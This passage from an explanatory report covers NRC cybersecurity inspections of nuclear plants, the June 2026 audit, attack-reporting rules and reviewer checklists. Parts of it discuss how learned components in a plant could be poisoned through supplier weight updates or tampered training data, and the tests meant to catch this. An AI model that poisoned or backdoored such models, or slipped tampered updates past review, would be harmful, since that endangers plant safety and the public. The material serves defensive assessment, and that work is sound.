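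The evidence transfers less well, because the maker of a device that reads scans may be able to retest it on thousands of patients, whereas the example plant has only 11 pump failures to test on. An advance plan also describes the changes that an honest supplier expects to make, and a poisoned update can look like one of them. The plan should therefore require fresh evidence about the training data for each update. It could reasonably cover retraining with the same inputs for the same use, but a new use should always require a new assessment.

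### How the inspectors work

From 2022 to 2025, NRC inspectors examined each operating plant's cybersecurity every two years. In 2026 they moved to a three-year cycle, which reduces the number of inspections from 27 a year to 19, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The team still has two inspectors but now has one contractor instead of two. NRC staff said the goal was to balance resources with safety significance. For plants restarting after a shutdown, they increased the number of inspections from one to two, with one before fuel loading and one after.

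The inspection starts with a request for documents about 120 days before the visit. The inspectors then spend a week on site, with about 70 hours of direct inspection. They choose three critical systems, one each from safety, "important to safety" and security. To choose the first two, they can use the Birnbaum value, which NRC treats as a rough estimate of how much the yearly risk of core damage rises if a component fails. If that risk is 1 in 100,000 with a pump controller working and 3 in 100,000 with it failed, the controller's value is 2 in 100,000. Inspectors should consider a component significant if its value is above 1 in a million, and this controller's value is 20 times that.

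Prioritizing by Birnbaum value is a sensible way to use limited time, but the value covers one failed component at a time, so it can understate the importance of shared tools such as the calibration laptop. Inspectors are also told to consider boundary devices, scanning stations and monitoring systems, which partly makes up for this.

For the systems they choose, inspectors check, among other things, whether:

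- the operator reviews the effectiveness of its cybersecurity program at least every 24 months, or as often as its plan requires;
- the network boundaries still match the approved plan;
- staff control who can connect portable devices, and record it;
- the operator analysed changes before making them and confirmed that patches removed the flaws;
- purchase contracts include security requirements.

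An optional part of the inspection procedure covers incident response drills, staff training and changes to the cybersecurity plan. The NRC has told inspectors to keep to the minimum sample unless a larger one would add value, so several years could pass without anyone from the agency watching a drill.

An operator can shorten the inspection to about 45 hours by demonstrating a realistic attack on a test network that matches its own. The inspectors observe the test at least 120 days before their visit. Weaknesses that the operator finds this way stay out of the inspection report, which gives operators a reason to test thoroughly but means the public learns less about the results. Operators may also submit performance figures, such as the number of unauthorised devices connected to CDAs. A count of zero is reassuring only if the operator had a good way of detecting such devices.

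The procedure fits learned components poorly. It has no specific requirements for training data or weights, and inspectors may leave out both of the example plant's models, since one is not a CDA and the other is a low-consequence asset. If they chose the ranking model, its supplier would have sent 12 sets of weights since their last visit. They would have to judge how the operator handles updates, because the version they inspected would soon be replaced.

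### What inspections find, and the audit of June 2026

The 339 deficiencies mentioned earlier average about six per plant, or roughly three per inspection. Cybersecurity has produced more findings than any other part of the NRC's security inspections since 2022. The number has fallen over that time, but inspectors still find new issues at each site.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the inspection program between May 2025 and February 2026 to determine whether it was "robust and adaptive to evolving cyber threats". The auditors interviewed staff, inspectors and contractors, surveyed operators, analysed inspection records, and followed one inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania from planning to final report.

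They concluded that the program was fundamentally robust and adaptive, but found four weaknesses:

- **Unclear guidance.** This is behind the disagreements over controls described earlier. The inspection procedure also does not explain to operators how NRC staff may change the findings when they meet after every inspection.
- **Thin training requirements.** Eight of the 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience. The NRC's contract included quarterly training sessions for inspectors, but the agency had not asked for them.
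- **Burdensome document requests.** Of 109 initial requests, 64% went out later than the standard 120 days before the visit, and 46% gave operators less than the full 36 days to reply. One allowed as few as eight days. Nine of the 11 operators that answered the survey said the initial request asked for unnecessary or redundant information.
- **Inaccurate time records.** Eight inspectors charged cybersecurity work to a safety code. The auditors found no case in which this led to a wrong bill.

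The audit made nine recommendations. The first, for clearer guidance on the controls, is probably the most useful. Others call for refresher training, recorded training sessions, a clearer account of the post-inspection meetings, and a check of what the NRC already holds before it requests documents. Four of the nine concern time codes. The NRC made no formal comments and waived the closing meeting. The auditors asked it to report within 30 days on what it had done or planned.

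The favourable verdict is limited because the auditors did not test whether an inspection would find a weakness that an attacker could use. They defined "robust" as having qualified inspectors, efficient processes and enough resources, and "adaptive" largely as learning from experience and keeping up with threats. The new schedule also makes the training problem harder. With 24 inspectors and two on each team, the average inspector would go from about 2.3 inspections a year to 1.6.

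### Reporting an attack

Operators also have to tell the NRC about certain attacks without waiting for an inspection. eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*, the text of 10 CFR 73.77, sets the deadlines, and NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023) gives examples:

| Deadline after discovery | What the operator reports or records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | An attack that harmed a protected function | An attack disrupts the intrusion alarms |
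| 4 hours | An attack that could have done so, or a suspected attack by someone with access | Staff find malicious software on a CDA before it does any harm |
| 8 hours | Signs that someone is gathering information or planning an attack | A stranger near the plant scans for wireless networks |
| 24 hours | A weakness in the program, recorded in the plant's own corrective action program | Staff miss a scheduled vulnerability assessment |

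An attack that stays on the office network and exploits no CDA generally does not have to be reported within four hours. At the example plant, the operator might therefore not have to report an intruder who altered the pump ranking. If the intruder's software copied the historian's records out of the plant, the operator would probably have to report it within eight hours, because the guide treats such theft as a sign of intelligence gathering.

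The reporting rule dates from November 2015. In its June 2026 proposal, NRC stated that no licensee had made a notification under the rule. Licensees had instead used the general channels for safety and security events. NRC proposed to have them report only through those channels, removing the separate cybersecurity notifications and withdrawing the guide.

The absence of notifications does not mean there have been no incidents. The existing rule lets operators avoid a second report if an event is also reportable under the general safety provisions. The NRC's account implies that operators reported some incidents that way, but it gives no number. Many examples in the 2023 guide also come from real events at facilities the NRC regulates, or from discussions with operators about whether an event was reportable.

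It does suggest that operators have not found many attacks on protected equipment that they thought needed a separate report. The guide encourages them to report early and withdraw the notice if they were wrong, so one might have expected at least a few false alarms.

Undiscovered attacks are a bigger problem for using this record as evidence of safety. The 55 operating plants have accumulated roughly 550 plant-years under the rule. Even if no attacks had been reported through any channel, the 3/n bound would put the rate of discovered and reported attacks below about 0.5% per plant per year, or 0.3 a year across the country. If operators discovered and reported only one attack in ten, the absence of reports would be compatible with about three attacks a year. The calculation assumes that attacks are independent chance events, but attacks in a coordinated campaign would not be independent.

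Using the general channels makes sense because operators already use them and staff would have fewer rules to remember during an emergency. But the operator would choose the channel according to the function affected, and an attempted attack may not have affected any function. Under the present rule, a general report of a cyber event should also state which cybersecurity criterion the event meets. The NRC plans to remove the references to 73.77 from its event report form. Unless the NRC keeps some other label, cyber incidents could become harder to count, and the same incident at several plants could become harder to notice.

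### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who did not carry out the assessment can judge whether it is complete by choosing a few assets and following each one through these questions:

| Subject | What the reviewer should be able to confirm | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The list starts from protected functions and matches a physical walkdown | It contains only permanently installed equipment |
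| Exclusions | Each one has a written reason and names the fact that would overturn it | The reason is "not connected" |
| Attack paths | They cover physical access, wired and wireless networks, portable devices and suppliers | The analysis assumes that only one system fails at a time |
| Consequences | The team considered false readings and hidden changes as well as equipment that stops | Safety depends on staff noticing something that the attacker could hide |
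| Controls | For each control, the operator applies it, uses an alternative against the same threat, or shows that the threat is absent | A locked cabinet counts as protection against an infected laptop |
| Detection and response | Staff have practised the response and can finish it in time | The time allowed starts at the alarm instead of the attack |
| Changes | Recent changes have evaluations dated before installation | The trusted copy is older than the installed program |
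| Open problems | Each has an owner and a deadline | The same problem returns at every review |

For a learned component, the reviewer also needs these entries:

| Subject | What the reviewer should be able to confirm | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The hash of the running weights matches the version that engineers tested | The record gives only the program's version number |
| Training data | The operator knows where the records came from and who could alter the rare failures | Nobody can say who labelled them |
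| Use | People use the output only as the classification assumes | Staff have reduced independent measurements since then |
| Test evidence | The results give the number of independent cases and the conditions they cover | Hourly readings from one pump count as separate tests |
| Deliberate attack | Testers searched for harmful inputs, and the claimed failure rate excludes tampering | The assessment treats random errors as a substitute for attacks |
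| Limits | Equipment outside the model contains its worst output | The limit is a setting on the model's own server |
| Shared dependencies | The operator has listed everything the model shares with the protection system | The list covers networks but not laptops, kiosks or suppliers |
| Drift | Someone compares predictions with what technicians find, and can withdraw the model | The only check is whether readings look normal |
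| Updates | The operator set the pass marks before testing and compared the update with the first accepted version | The supplier chose the tests after training |
| Going back | Staff have restored an old version and worked without the model | The old weights exist, but the software that ran them does not |
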